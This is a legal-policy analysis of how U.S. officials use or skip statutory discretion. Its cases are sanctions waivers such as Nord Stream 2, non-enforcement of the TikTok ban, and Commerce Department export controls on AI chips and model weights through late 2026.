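The CBW Act has one of the stricter waiver clauses. As codified, it requires that a waiver be "essential to the national security interests of the United States". Other laws set a lower standard. The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of 1996, which penalized foreign companies for investing in Iranian oil and gas, at first required only that a waiver be "important to the national interest". The No Technology for Terror Act, which contains a license rule for Iran, requires only that a waiver be "in the national interests".

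| Standard | Law | Notice to Congress | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Essential to" national security interests | CBW Act | Certification and written rationale, 15 days ahead | Parts of the sanctions on Russia and Sudan |
| "Important to" the national interest | Iran and Libya Sanctions Act, original text | Report 30 days ahead | Three investors in an Iranian gas field, 1998 |
| "In" the national interest | Protecting Europe's Energy Security Act of 2019 | Report giving the waiver | The company behind Nord Stream 2, 2021 |

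Whether a waiver must serve the "national interest" or a "national security interest" matters as much as the adjective attached to that interest. Better relations with an ally are plainly in the national interest, but an official would find it harder to justify calling them a national security interest.

No court seems to have overturned a sanctions waiver on the ground that it was not essential or important, and these clauses leave that judgment to the President. Officials have issued waivers even under the strictest wording. The State Department certified that it was essential to waive parts of the CBW Act's sanctions on Russia and, in 2025, on Sudan. A strict clause mainly makes a waiver more awkward to use, because an official has to explain what would go wrong without it and opponents have two weeks or more to attack the explanation.

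Congress can also name a narrower ground for a waiver than the national interest. *National Security Act of 2024* (2024), a guide to that year's sanctions laws by the advocacy group FDD Action, describes a provision that lets the President waive sanctions on supporters of Hamas if they would keep the United States from honoring an agreement on American troops stationed abroad. Outsiders can check that claim against the agreement, but they have no similar text for checking a claim about the national interest.

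### Nord Stream 2

The Nord Stream 2 pipeline runs under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Many members of Congress opposed it because it would let Russia sell gas to Europe without sending it through Ukraine. Congress passed the Protecting Europe's Energy Security Act (PEESA) in December 2019 and widened it a year later. Like INKSNA, the act works through a report to Congress, in which the State Department names the ships, companies and people helping to build the pipeline. Those named are subject to sanctions "unless waived" (Blinken, 2021, *Nord Stream 2 and European Energy Security*).

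Blinken's report of May 19, 2021, named four vessels, five entities and one individual. Among them were Nord Stream 2 AG, the company in charge of the project, and its chief executive, Matthias Warnig. According to Hart Energy, an industry news outlet, the report concluded that both had engaged in sanctionable activity, and Blinken immediately waived the sanctions on them. The waivers had no end date, but he could rescind them. Sanctions still applied to others in the report, including the owners of ships working for Nord Stream 2 AG, and affected 13 ships.

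Blinken gave diplomatic reasons. In a statement quoted by S&P Global, he cited European energy security and Biden's pledge to "rebuild relationships with our allies and partners". Germany wanted the nearly finished pipeline, and its relations with Washington had deteriorated under Trump. Blinken also said the administration still opposed the project.

In a letter to Blinken that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published, a group of House members expressed "deep disappointment" at the waiver. But they welcomed the administration's acknowledgment that the company and its officers had for months engaged in conduct that required sanctions.

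Senior Republicans Risch and McCaul (2021) told Blinken in a letter of May 25 that he had "made the legal connection" to section 228 of CAATSA. That section requires sanctions on a foreign person who the President determines has knowingly facilitated a "significant transaction", including a deceptive one, for someone already under Russia sanctions. Risch and McCaul based their argument on Blinken's report, which had listed Nord Stream 2 AG for facilitating deceptive or structured transactions to obtain ships. One apparent partner, a company that reportedly owned two of the ships, had been on the sanctions list since the Obama administration.

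Their argument was incomplete because section 228 also requires a determination that the transaction was significant. But a waiver under PEESA could not remove a duty under CAATSA, and Blinken's PEESA finding had supplied much of the evidence needed under CAATSA.

Builders finished the pipeline in September 2021, while the waiver was in force. Germany halted its certification on February 22, 2022, after Russia recognized two breakaway regions of Ukraine. The next day, Biden announced sanctions on Nord Stream 2 AG and its officers, 280 days after Blinken waived them. The administration could act quickly because it had already made the finding and only had to end the waiver.

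### A ban that needed no finding

Congress gave the President much less discretion in the law on TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. It passed the law in April 2024 as part of *118th Congress Public Law 50*, which also contained the sanctions powers that Biden was slow to delegate. The law made it illegal for app stores and internet hosting companies to distribute or support an app controlled by a foreign adversary. It named ByteDance and TikTok, so the President did not have to determine that they were a threat. The ban took effect automatically 270 days after enactment, on January 19, 2025.

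The President could extend that date once, by up to 90 days, if he certified three things to Congress:

- the parties had identified a path to a qualifying sale
- there was evidence of significant progress toward it
- binding legal agreements were in place to complete it within the extension

A company that broke the ban faced a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result. Under the law, the Attorney General "shall" investigate possible violations and "shall pursue enforcement" after determining that one has occurred. The law gave nobody else the power to seek the penalties.

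The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) explains that the justices rejected a free speech challenge because the ban served the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China.

The TikTok ban worked as Congress intended for about 12 hours. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores, Oracle and Akamai stopped hosting it, and TikTok shut down its American service (Rozenshtein, 2025, *The TikTok ban that wasn't*). Biden had said he would leave enforcement to his successor. Trump, who would take office the next day, promised to protect companies from liability, and Oracle and Akamai restored service that evening.

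### The postponements and the letters

On January 20, Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. The Congressional Research Service noted that he neither cited the statutory extension nor claimed any progress toward a sale. He may also have been too late to use the extension, since it moves the date on which the ban "would otherwise apply", and that date had passed.

In *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement*, Rozenshtein (2025) suggests another reason. No sale was under way, so Trump would have had to make a false certification. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, thinks even a fraudulent certification would probably have given the companies real legal protection, which the order did not provide.

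Trump postponed enforcement four more times. Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority* gives the five periods as 75, 75, 90, 90 and 120 days. Some overlapped, but together they covered about a year.

Apple and Google wanted more than a promise not to enforce the law. The Justice Department wrote to them on January 30, and both replied within two weeks. On February 11, then-Attorney General Pam Bondi answered in *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (Bondi, 2025) that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them for the first 75 days. She based this on her control of federal litigation and her power to enter settlements that limit what the executive branch can do later. Her letters mention nothing that either company gave in return. Both companies then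 put TikTok back in their app stores.

Bondi set out a constitutional theory in further letters on April 5, which appear in the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025). She read Article II as giving the President responsibility for national security and foreign policy. Trump had determined that an "abrupt shutdown" of TikTok would interfere with those duties. Bondi concluded that the law was "properly read not to infringe upon" the President's core powers, and that the companies had therefore not violated it.

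The Attorney General's duty to pursue enforcement begins only after she determines that someone violated the law, so the finding of no violation kept the duty from arising. But Bondi's letters of April 5 also cleared the companies for conduct through June 19. About half of that period was still in the future, and no review of the facts could have supported a finding about conduct that had not happened yet.

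### The argument over the President's power

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, makes three main objections. First, Congress has its own power over foreign commerce, which covers a ban on a foreign-owned app. Second, the Supreme Court let a President override a statute in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), but that case concerned his exclusive power to recognize foreign states and their territory, and the Court kept its ruling narrow. Third, courts may choose a reading that avoids a constitutional problem only when the text is ambiguous, and a law that allows one 90-day extension on stated conditions is not ambiguous about whether the President may grant five without meeting them.

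Rozenshtein also warns that a President could use the same theory to set aside sanctions and trade laws. Almost every such law affects foreign policy, so if the President's objection were enough to set one aside, it is hard to see which mandatory sanctions would still bind the President.

The main defense of the policy is a single Justice Department paragraph that cites no court decision. A better defense would be that a sale needed China's consent, and shutting down the app might have ended the negotiations. The law also provides for a late sale, because the ban "shall cease to apply" once a qualifying sale is complete. But Congress had decided that the ban should stay in force until then, to pressure ByteDance to sell.

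Bondi's theory also goes well beyond the department's 1995 advice, which rejected general foreign policy reasons for delaying a finding under the CBW Act. Bondi treated a foreign policy reason as sufficient even though the statute set a date and limited any extension.

### How the matter ended

TikTok announced in January 2026 that a new joint venture had taken over its American operations. CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban* reports that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX together own 45 percent of the venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent threshold at which the law would treat the venture as controlled by a foreign adversary.

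Besides meeting the ownership requirement, a qualifying sale must rule out "any operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. Investors in two competing companies sued in March 2026, arguing that the deal failed this test because ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the American venture, which retrains it on American data (CBS News, *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*, 2026).

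That description, if accurate, is hard to reconcile with the statute's text. But although Congress let the ban begin without a presidential decision, it defined the qualifying sale that would end the ban as one that "the President determines", through an interagency process, meets both tests.

The government is relying on that wording. Ballou (2026), the investors' lawyer, quotes the government's description of the suit in *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* as a challenge to "presidential determinations made through an interagency process". In the same filing, he asked to add a former TikTok employee who says he has detailed knowledge of the continuing ties, and the court agreed in late April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government asked the D.C. Circuit to dismiss the case, arguing that it was filed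 too late and that the people who brought it had no right to sue. In July the court left that request to the judges who will hear the merits, and the case was still pending in November.

### Choosing cases and suspending a law

Every enforcement agency ignores some violations. It may lack staff or evidence, or the violator may have fixed the problem. Courts generally accept such choices, but the Congressional Research Service notes that lower courts have sometimes struck down broad enforcement policies.

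Suppose one company had hosted TikTok for a week after the ban began, while it moved its customers' data, and another had hosted it for a year. The Attorney General would be choosing between cases on their facts if she investigated both companies and sued only the second, but she would be suspending the law if she announced beforehand that any company could host TikTok for a year. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 declared it illegal for the Crown to suspend laws without Parliament's consent, and the U.S. Constitution requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed".

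The line is not always this clear. An agency with a small budget may reasonably announce that it will pursue the worst offenders first, even though everyone else can then infer that they are probably safe. An agency may also stop enforcing a rule that it wrote and can repeal, as BIS did in 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports. The TikTok orders had neither justification. They covered every provider, applied to future conduct and did not cite limited resources. They also replaced a limit on delay that Congress had written into the statute.

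### Why a company may still face liability

The government usually has five years to seek a civil penalty. For a company that hosted TikTok on January 19, 2025, that period ends in January 2030, a year after the next presidential term begins. If the sale qualifies, it ended the ban for the future, but the law has no express provision canceling penalties for earlier violations after a sale.

The maximum penalty for a hosting company would be roughly $850 billion, based on about 170 million American users. A court could impose far less, and app stores risk less because they would owe penalties only for users who downloaded or updated the app through them. Still, Rozenshtein reports that Akamai warned investors in February 2025 of "no assurance" it would escape liability, and he adds that the threat of penalties gives the President leverage over these companies in unrelated disputes.

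A company's best defense would be entrapment by estoppel, which protects people who reasonably relied on an official's statement that their conduct was legal. According to Rozenshtein, who draws on the legal scholar Zachary Price, the Supreme Court has applied the idea in a few cases. In 1965, for example, it protected demonstrators after police had told them they could protest at a particular spot. Lower courts have read those cases narrowly, sometimes protecting people who were told that an act was lawful but generally not people who were told only that nobody would prosecute. Otherwise a President could suspend any law by promising not to enforce it.

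Rozenshtein doubted in January 2025 that the defense would work for large companies with expert lawyers, especially since they had obeyed the ban at first. Bondi's later letters strengthen the companies' position because she told each one by name that it had committed no violation, which goes further than promising not to sue. Apple and Google can also cite her release of claims against them, which her April letters to Akamai, Amazon and Microsoft do not include. But a court that rejected her reading of the law could also doubt that sophisticated companies had reasonably believed it.

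The risk lasts longer for most sanctions. Public Law 118-50 also extended the limitation period for violations of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act from five years to ten. FDD Action notes that the longer period also covers export controls issued under that act, though most export controls now rest on ECRA, where the five-year period still applies. A bank that handled a forbidden payment in December 2026 because an official had promised not to enforce the sanctions could face a penalty case until December 2036.

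## What current law leaves to the Commerce Department on AI chips and models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote most of the limits on AI chips itself, so it can change them without relying on a theory of presidential power. The Attorney General needed such a theory to set aside the TikTok ban because Congress had written it. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) requires Commerce to keep a control list and run a licensing system, but it does not mention AI chips, set a performance limit or name the countries that may not buy them. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes Commerce as free to allow or block exports of advanced chips "without congressional input".

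BIS began restricting AI chips in October 2022 and has expanded the controls since then "in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The main entries on the Commerce Control List are 3A090, for the chips, and 4A090, for computers and servers that contain them. BIS can rewrite those entries, approve licenses despite them or decline to pursue a violation. ECRA permits nearly all of this, though Nvidia and AMD's 2025 agreement to pay a share of revenue for licenses is hard to reconcile with the act.

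### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, five days before it left office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes three tiers of countries. Exports to 19 low-risk destinations were generally unrestricted, exports to 25 embargoed destinations (including China) were effectively prohibited, and exports to all other countries were capped. Companies had until May 15 to comply.

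Chipmakers and many middle-tier countries objected, arguing that the limits could push buyers toward Chinese technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. On May 13, two days before the compliance date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to BIS's *News and Updates* page. BIS promised to issue a regulation formalizing the rescission and, at an unspecified date, a replacement rule.

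The formal rescission took effect on November 19, 2026, 555 days after the announcement. In late February of that year, Commerce had sent a draft replacement to the White House office that reviews regulations. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes the draft's system, which was based on the size of the buyer's computing cluster. Purchases of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would have received quick approval. At 200,000 or more, the buyer's government would have had to negotiate with Washington, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. The draft then disappeared from the office's tracking system without explanation.

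BIS did not skip any legal duty when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. No statute had required the rule or set a date for replacing it, and ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act meant that BIS did not have to invite public comment first. The older chip controls also stayed in force, so Commerce was still controlling exports as ECRA requires.

But the announcement left exporters unsure which requirements still applied. In 2023 BIS had begun requiring a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the company would use them in another country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of this requirement elsewhere in the regulations, so an exporter could reasonably have thought that the order not to enforce the rule covered the requirement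 too. BIS later said in guidance that it did not. According to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, the only controls BIS was declining to enforce were those based on a shipment's destination, and only in transactions that involved no company from China or another arms-embargoed country.

BIS handled a different rule more carefully. In September 2025 it began applying the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. That November it suspended the change through a final rule in the Federal Register, with the suspension to end on November 9, 2026, unless BIS extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists a later notice extending the suspension. Exporters could look up what had stopped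 applying and when it was due to return, which they could not do with the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Who controls model weights now

The AI Diffusion Rule also contained the first American export control on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training and needs to run. BIS gave them their own entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091. The entry covered only models that were trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and whose developers keep the weights private, known as closed models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the rule did not restrict publishing the weights of open models. The rule also set security standards for storing closed weights abroad.

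BIS never applied the control, but it stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed the entry along with a companion provision that covered some weights produced abroad, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. A company that sent covered weights overseas without a license between May 15, 2025, and that removal broke the rule. The practical risk is small because BIS had publicly promised not to enforce the rule and later wrote that it "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), but the five-year limit on penalties has not run out.

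The list now has no entry for model weights. Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download generally fall outside the export rules. Under the general restrictions, a company still needs a license to send unpublished weights to a fully embargoed country, to most firms on the Entity List, or to anyone it knows will use them for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. BIS can also tell a particular company that a specific transfer needs a license. Otherwise, an American developer can generally send the weights of its best model abroad without a license, in principle even to an ordinary commercial customer in China.

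Commerce has no clear duty to do more. ECRA does not mention model weights, and the executive branch has not identified them under section 1758, so that section does not require a control. The act's requirement to deny licenses for exports that would contribute materially to weapons projects applies only where a company needs a license.

Removing the entry was therefore a lawful choice, but it leaves an odd gap. BIS restricts the chips that a Chinese company would need to train an advanced model, but it has no specific restriction on sending that company a finished model. Developers of the leading closed models keep their weights private mostly out of commercial self-interest, since they would have little left to sell if they gave them away.

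### The H20 and H200 licenses

BIS can also change what reaches China without rewriting the list of controlled chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers to be slow enough to stay under the American limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a license anyway. Capacity's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports that Nvidia largely shelved its efforts to sell such lower-powered chips in China as a result. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. The government had closed and reopened a market worth billions of dollars in about three months without publishing a rule.

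The H200 is considerably more powerful. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send it to China under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the applicant could show a good reason to approve. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it. BIS carried out his decision in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15 and replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips.

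Applicants must show that the sale will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer has adequate compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. BIS also capped the volume of each product going to China at 50 percent of the volume sold to American customers.

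Neither the old presumption nor the new policy came from Congress. ECRA's notice requirement for countries that support terrorism does not cover China. So BIS did not need to find that the H200 was safe to sell, certify anything, or wait for Congress to object. Kessler still gave a reason for the policy, saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", which fits ECRA's stated concern for economic competitiveness.

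Details of the approvals came out in November 2026, first in a New York Times investigation and then in licensing records that Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on November 19. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 11 Chinese buyers had licenses for almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. Tencent accounted for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. No chips had shipped under the licenses by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

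The number measures authorized sales rather than actual sales. A license allows a company to sell but doesn't require it to, and BIS can suspend or revoke the license before the goods leave. The Standard also cites an August statement in which Nvidia said its revenue from sales to Chinese data centers was near zero.

The more serious complaint is about who the buyers are. According to Lau and colleagues, the Times investigation found that Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble them into servers. Some had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. Those ties do not prove that an approval was illegal. The Pentagon's list mainly limits what the Defense Department may buy and does not forbid exports. Commerce would have had to refuse a sale if it had concluded that the sale would contribute materially to nuclear explosives, missiles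 or another weapons project covered by ECRA. The act leaves that conclusion to Commerce, and a buyer's connection to a military supplier is far from enough to establish such a contribution.

BIS has used the same freedom for friendlier countries. In July 2026 it approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips there without individual licenses, citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its promises to invest in American data centers. In November BIS imposed a general license requirement for the Emirates but kept an exception for preapproved buyers, according to Holland & Knight.

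### Paying for a license

In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in exchange for export licenses. When he announced the H200 decision that December, he said the government would receive 25 percent.

ECRA prohibits Commerce from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application (50 U.S.C. § 4815). The best defense of the H20 arrangement is that the companies agreed to it and would pay on completed sales rather than on applications, so a company that received a license but sold nothing would owe nothing.

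Under that defense, the ban would cover little more than filing charges. But Congress wrote "in connection with", which is broader, and applied the ban to the government's consideration of the application as well. If officials would have refused the licenses without a promise to pay, the payment was a condition of approval, and it matters little that the money was due later. A company's consent is also a weak defense, because anyone who pays a prohibited fee to get a license could be said to have agreed to it.

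The Constitution may be a second obstacle, because Article I forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously barred the government from collecting a harbor charge from exporters, because the charge depended on the value of the cargo and not on the exporter's use of the harbor. A charge set as a percentage of chip revenue has the same defect. But the government could reply that chips made in Taiwan and shipped straight to China are not exports from a state.

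For the H200, the administration avoided some of these problems by using an import tariff. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200, under a trade law that allows tariffs for national security reasons. The H200 is made in Taiwan, and BIS's licensing rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test it before it can go to China. Chips bound for China must therefore enter the United States first, and the tariff applies when they do.

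An import tariff is not, on its face, a license fee or an export tax. A challenger would have to argue that the testing requirement and the tariff together amount to a charge for permission to export, and the government could answer that testing has its own security purpose. The legal case against the H20 agreement is much stronger. By August 2025 the government had published no regulation supporting it, and collecting the money would probably have violated ECRA's ban on fees. The agreement is the clearest example in chip licensing of officials exceeding their discretion, although the limit was a prohibition rather than a required step. Nvidia and AMD were best placed to object, but they wanted the licenses.

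### Who reviews the licenses

Case-by-case review depends on the people doing it and the information they have. In June 2025, GAO reported that BIS's budget had roughly doubled since fiscal year 2013, a 52 percent increase after inflation. Funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that examines foreign technology in American supply chains, which is separate from export licensing. The branch that reviews license applications and writes the export rules had only one more position in 2024 than in 2013.

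| Measure | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 |
| Companies and people added to the Entity List | 185 | 465 |
| Checks on foreign buyers and users | 1,033 | 1,509 |
| Positions in the licensing and rule-writing branch | 217 | 218 (in 2024) |

BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan for the whole bureau since 2016, and it stopped mentioning that plan in its budget requests after fiscal year 2017. Its officials told GAO that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. They said they had used a staffing model in 2024 to estimate their needs, but the material they gave GAO did not include it. Congress sets BIS's funding, so a staff shortage is not entirely the bureau's fault, but its inability to show how many people it needs is harder to excuse.

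The other departments also had trouble getting information from BIS. BIS handles applications in one computer system and sends them to State, Defense and Energy through another. It keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website, which only a few people at Defense and Energy could open. Energy officials said they sometimes did not know that a report existed. Reviewers told GAO that they had at times recommended denying an application just to start the formal dispute process, in which BIS has to share more information. These recommendations could make a lack of information look like a policy disagreement, and they took up time in a process that already has several rounds of appeals.

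GAO also looked into Defense's complaint that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee, the interagency body that settles licensing disputes, had agreed to those conditions. BIS acknowledged doing so for five. It said that the conditions on three of the five only repeated promises the exporter had already made, and that those on the other two concerned items or uses that were not part of the transaction. BIS said it had ultimately imposed conditions on the remaining two of the seven.

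BIS relied on its own 2014 memorandum on standard license terms. Defense officials replied that the memorandum did not allow BIS to act alone and that they were not sure the other departments had ever agreed to it. The officials had discovered the missing conditions by accident, when they looked up old licenses as precedents for new ones. BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to stop removing such conditions and to send disagreements to the dispute process instead. GAO pointed out that this would not necessarily fix the problem, because the seven licenses had already been through the dispute process.

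BIS's explanation may be right about each condition, and GAO did not link the seven licenses to AI chips. But Executive Order 12981 gives a department five days to appeal an Operating Committee decision it disagrees with, and a department cannot appeal a change it isn't told about. Removing an agreed condition without telling the departments therefore comes closer to skipping a required step than anything else GAO found, even if the condition was redundant. GAO judged BIS by federal internal control standards, not by whether it had violated the order. The staffing and information problems were poor management, and no statute sets a minimum for either.

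### Megaspeed

Commerce has even more freedom when it enforces the rules. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. According to a New York Times account summarized by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and Commerce then handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025.

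A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. That is plausible, since the Justice Department prosecutes export crimes and Commerce's agents ordinarily have to refer cases that might lead to charges. The order of events raises the suspicion that Nvidia's lawyers persuaded Commerce to drop the matter, but it is also consistent with the agents having finished their part.

Members of Congress criticized Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not acting sooner, and House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family had influenced him. The criticism grew after reports in October 2026 that American officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence. Senator Charles Schumer asked whether anyone had told officials not to investigate because of Huang's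 relationship with Trump (Mollenkamp 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, called on Lutnick to testify on December 10.

On November 23, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, about a year after giving up the criminal case. It could have listed Megaspeed at any time in between, because a listing requires only a reasonable belief, not a prosecution. Until the listing, a supplier that had no reason to suspect diversion could keep selling to Megaspeed under the ordinary rules.

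ECRA did not require Commerce to act faster, and it does not require BIS to bring a penalty case when it finds a violation. So the delay was lawful unless someone decided on it for a corrupt reason, such as protecting a family investment. That would violate other laws, but the inquiry has not established that this happened.

BIS decides whether to punish chip-related violations and how large the penalty should be. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for illegal shipments to China worth $126 million. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the statute allows. In June the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million, half the value of its $72 million in unlicensed shipments to the Chinese technology company Huawei and its affiliates. Bosch had reported itself and cooperated, which is a good reason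 for leniency, but BIS decided how much to reduce the penalty.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips as BIS tightened controls on China. Data centers there sold computing power to Chinese customers, and some of the chips were probably smuggled into China.

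BIS responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It released the text on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect on November 19, when it appeared in the Federal Register. The public may comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Companies had 30 days to complete qualifying shipments that were already on their way.

The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. TechCrunch,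 as cited by The Vanguard USA, estimated that this equals the full power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. A Norwegian data center could therefore rent 600 H200s to a Chinese company without triggering the requirement, but not 900. Splitting the 900 between two sites that share their workloads would not avoid the requirement, because the rule counts linked data centers together.

Suppliers must find out who their customers' customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data center will not provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

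BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. Companies with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce may add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The Secretary can therefore extend the license requirement to another country without a vote in Congress or a finding set by statute.

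Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ECRA gives these powers to the Secretary of Commerce, but it does not specify who must draft a rule, and BIS did issue this one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the announcement's wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. It also suggests that, in practice, whoever prevails at the White House controls BIS's discretion over chips.

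BIS's authority for most of the rule is fairly secure. It has long required licenses for goods that the exporter knows will serve a forbidden purpose, and renting chips in a data center to Chinese companies can be another such purpose. Its authority is less secure when a data center already has its chips and later takes on a Chinese customer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner or operator must then get authorization from BIS, even though the chips have not moved. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which ECRA lets it regulate.

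WilmerHale gives two reasons to doubt that reading. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the company did not send the user any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services, apparently because it thought it needed the law changed. Its support for the bill is not conclusive, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it already has. But the earlier advice is difficult to reconcile with that reading, and BIS's claim to authority is much weaker for chips that have already been installed than for new exports. If BIS is wrong here, it has claimed too much power rather than failed to carry out a duty.

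BIS went further and asserted that renting these chips to Chinese companies had been illegal all along. Its 2023 rule prohibited sending chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now reads those words to include selling the entity computing time, though the rule did not expressly say so. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". A data center that relied on the earlier official advice that the service itself fell outside the rules would have a respectable defense, unlike the companies that hosted TikTok on a promise of non-enforcement.

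Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license. Those that do not may "face future export restrictions", and BIS will decide which ones.

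## What courts can and cannot compel

Courts are much more willing to stop officials from doing what a statute forbids than to make them do what it requires. A judge can act on a missed deadline or an improper license only after someone sues, and most people who object to a sanctions or export decision have no right to sue. A plaintiff must show a personal injury, find a law that permits the suit, identify a specific duty, and overcome the courts' reluctance to supervise enforcement and timing. A plaintiff who succeeds usually wins an order requiring the agency to make a decision, which may still go against the plaintiff.

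### Who is injured

Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have standing, which means a specific injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A company on a sanctions list meets this test easily. When the government fails to impose a sanction, however, a foreign company or government keeps its trade, and almost no one else has an injury that gives them standing.

*United States v. Texas* (2023) made such suits harder. The Biden administration had told immigration officers to prioritize arresting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent arrivals. Texas and Louisiana argued that the word "shall" in the immigration statute required the Department of Homeland Security to act against a much wider group, as The Regulatory Review's *Standing and Vacatur in U.S v. Texas* explains. A trial judge agreed and struck down the policy nationwide. The Supreme Court reversed because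 the states had no "judicially cognizable interest" in the executive's policies on arrests and prosecutions, even if those policies cost them money.

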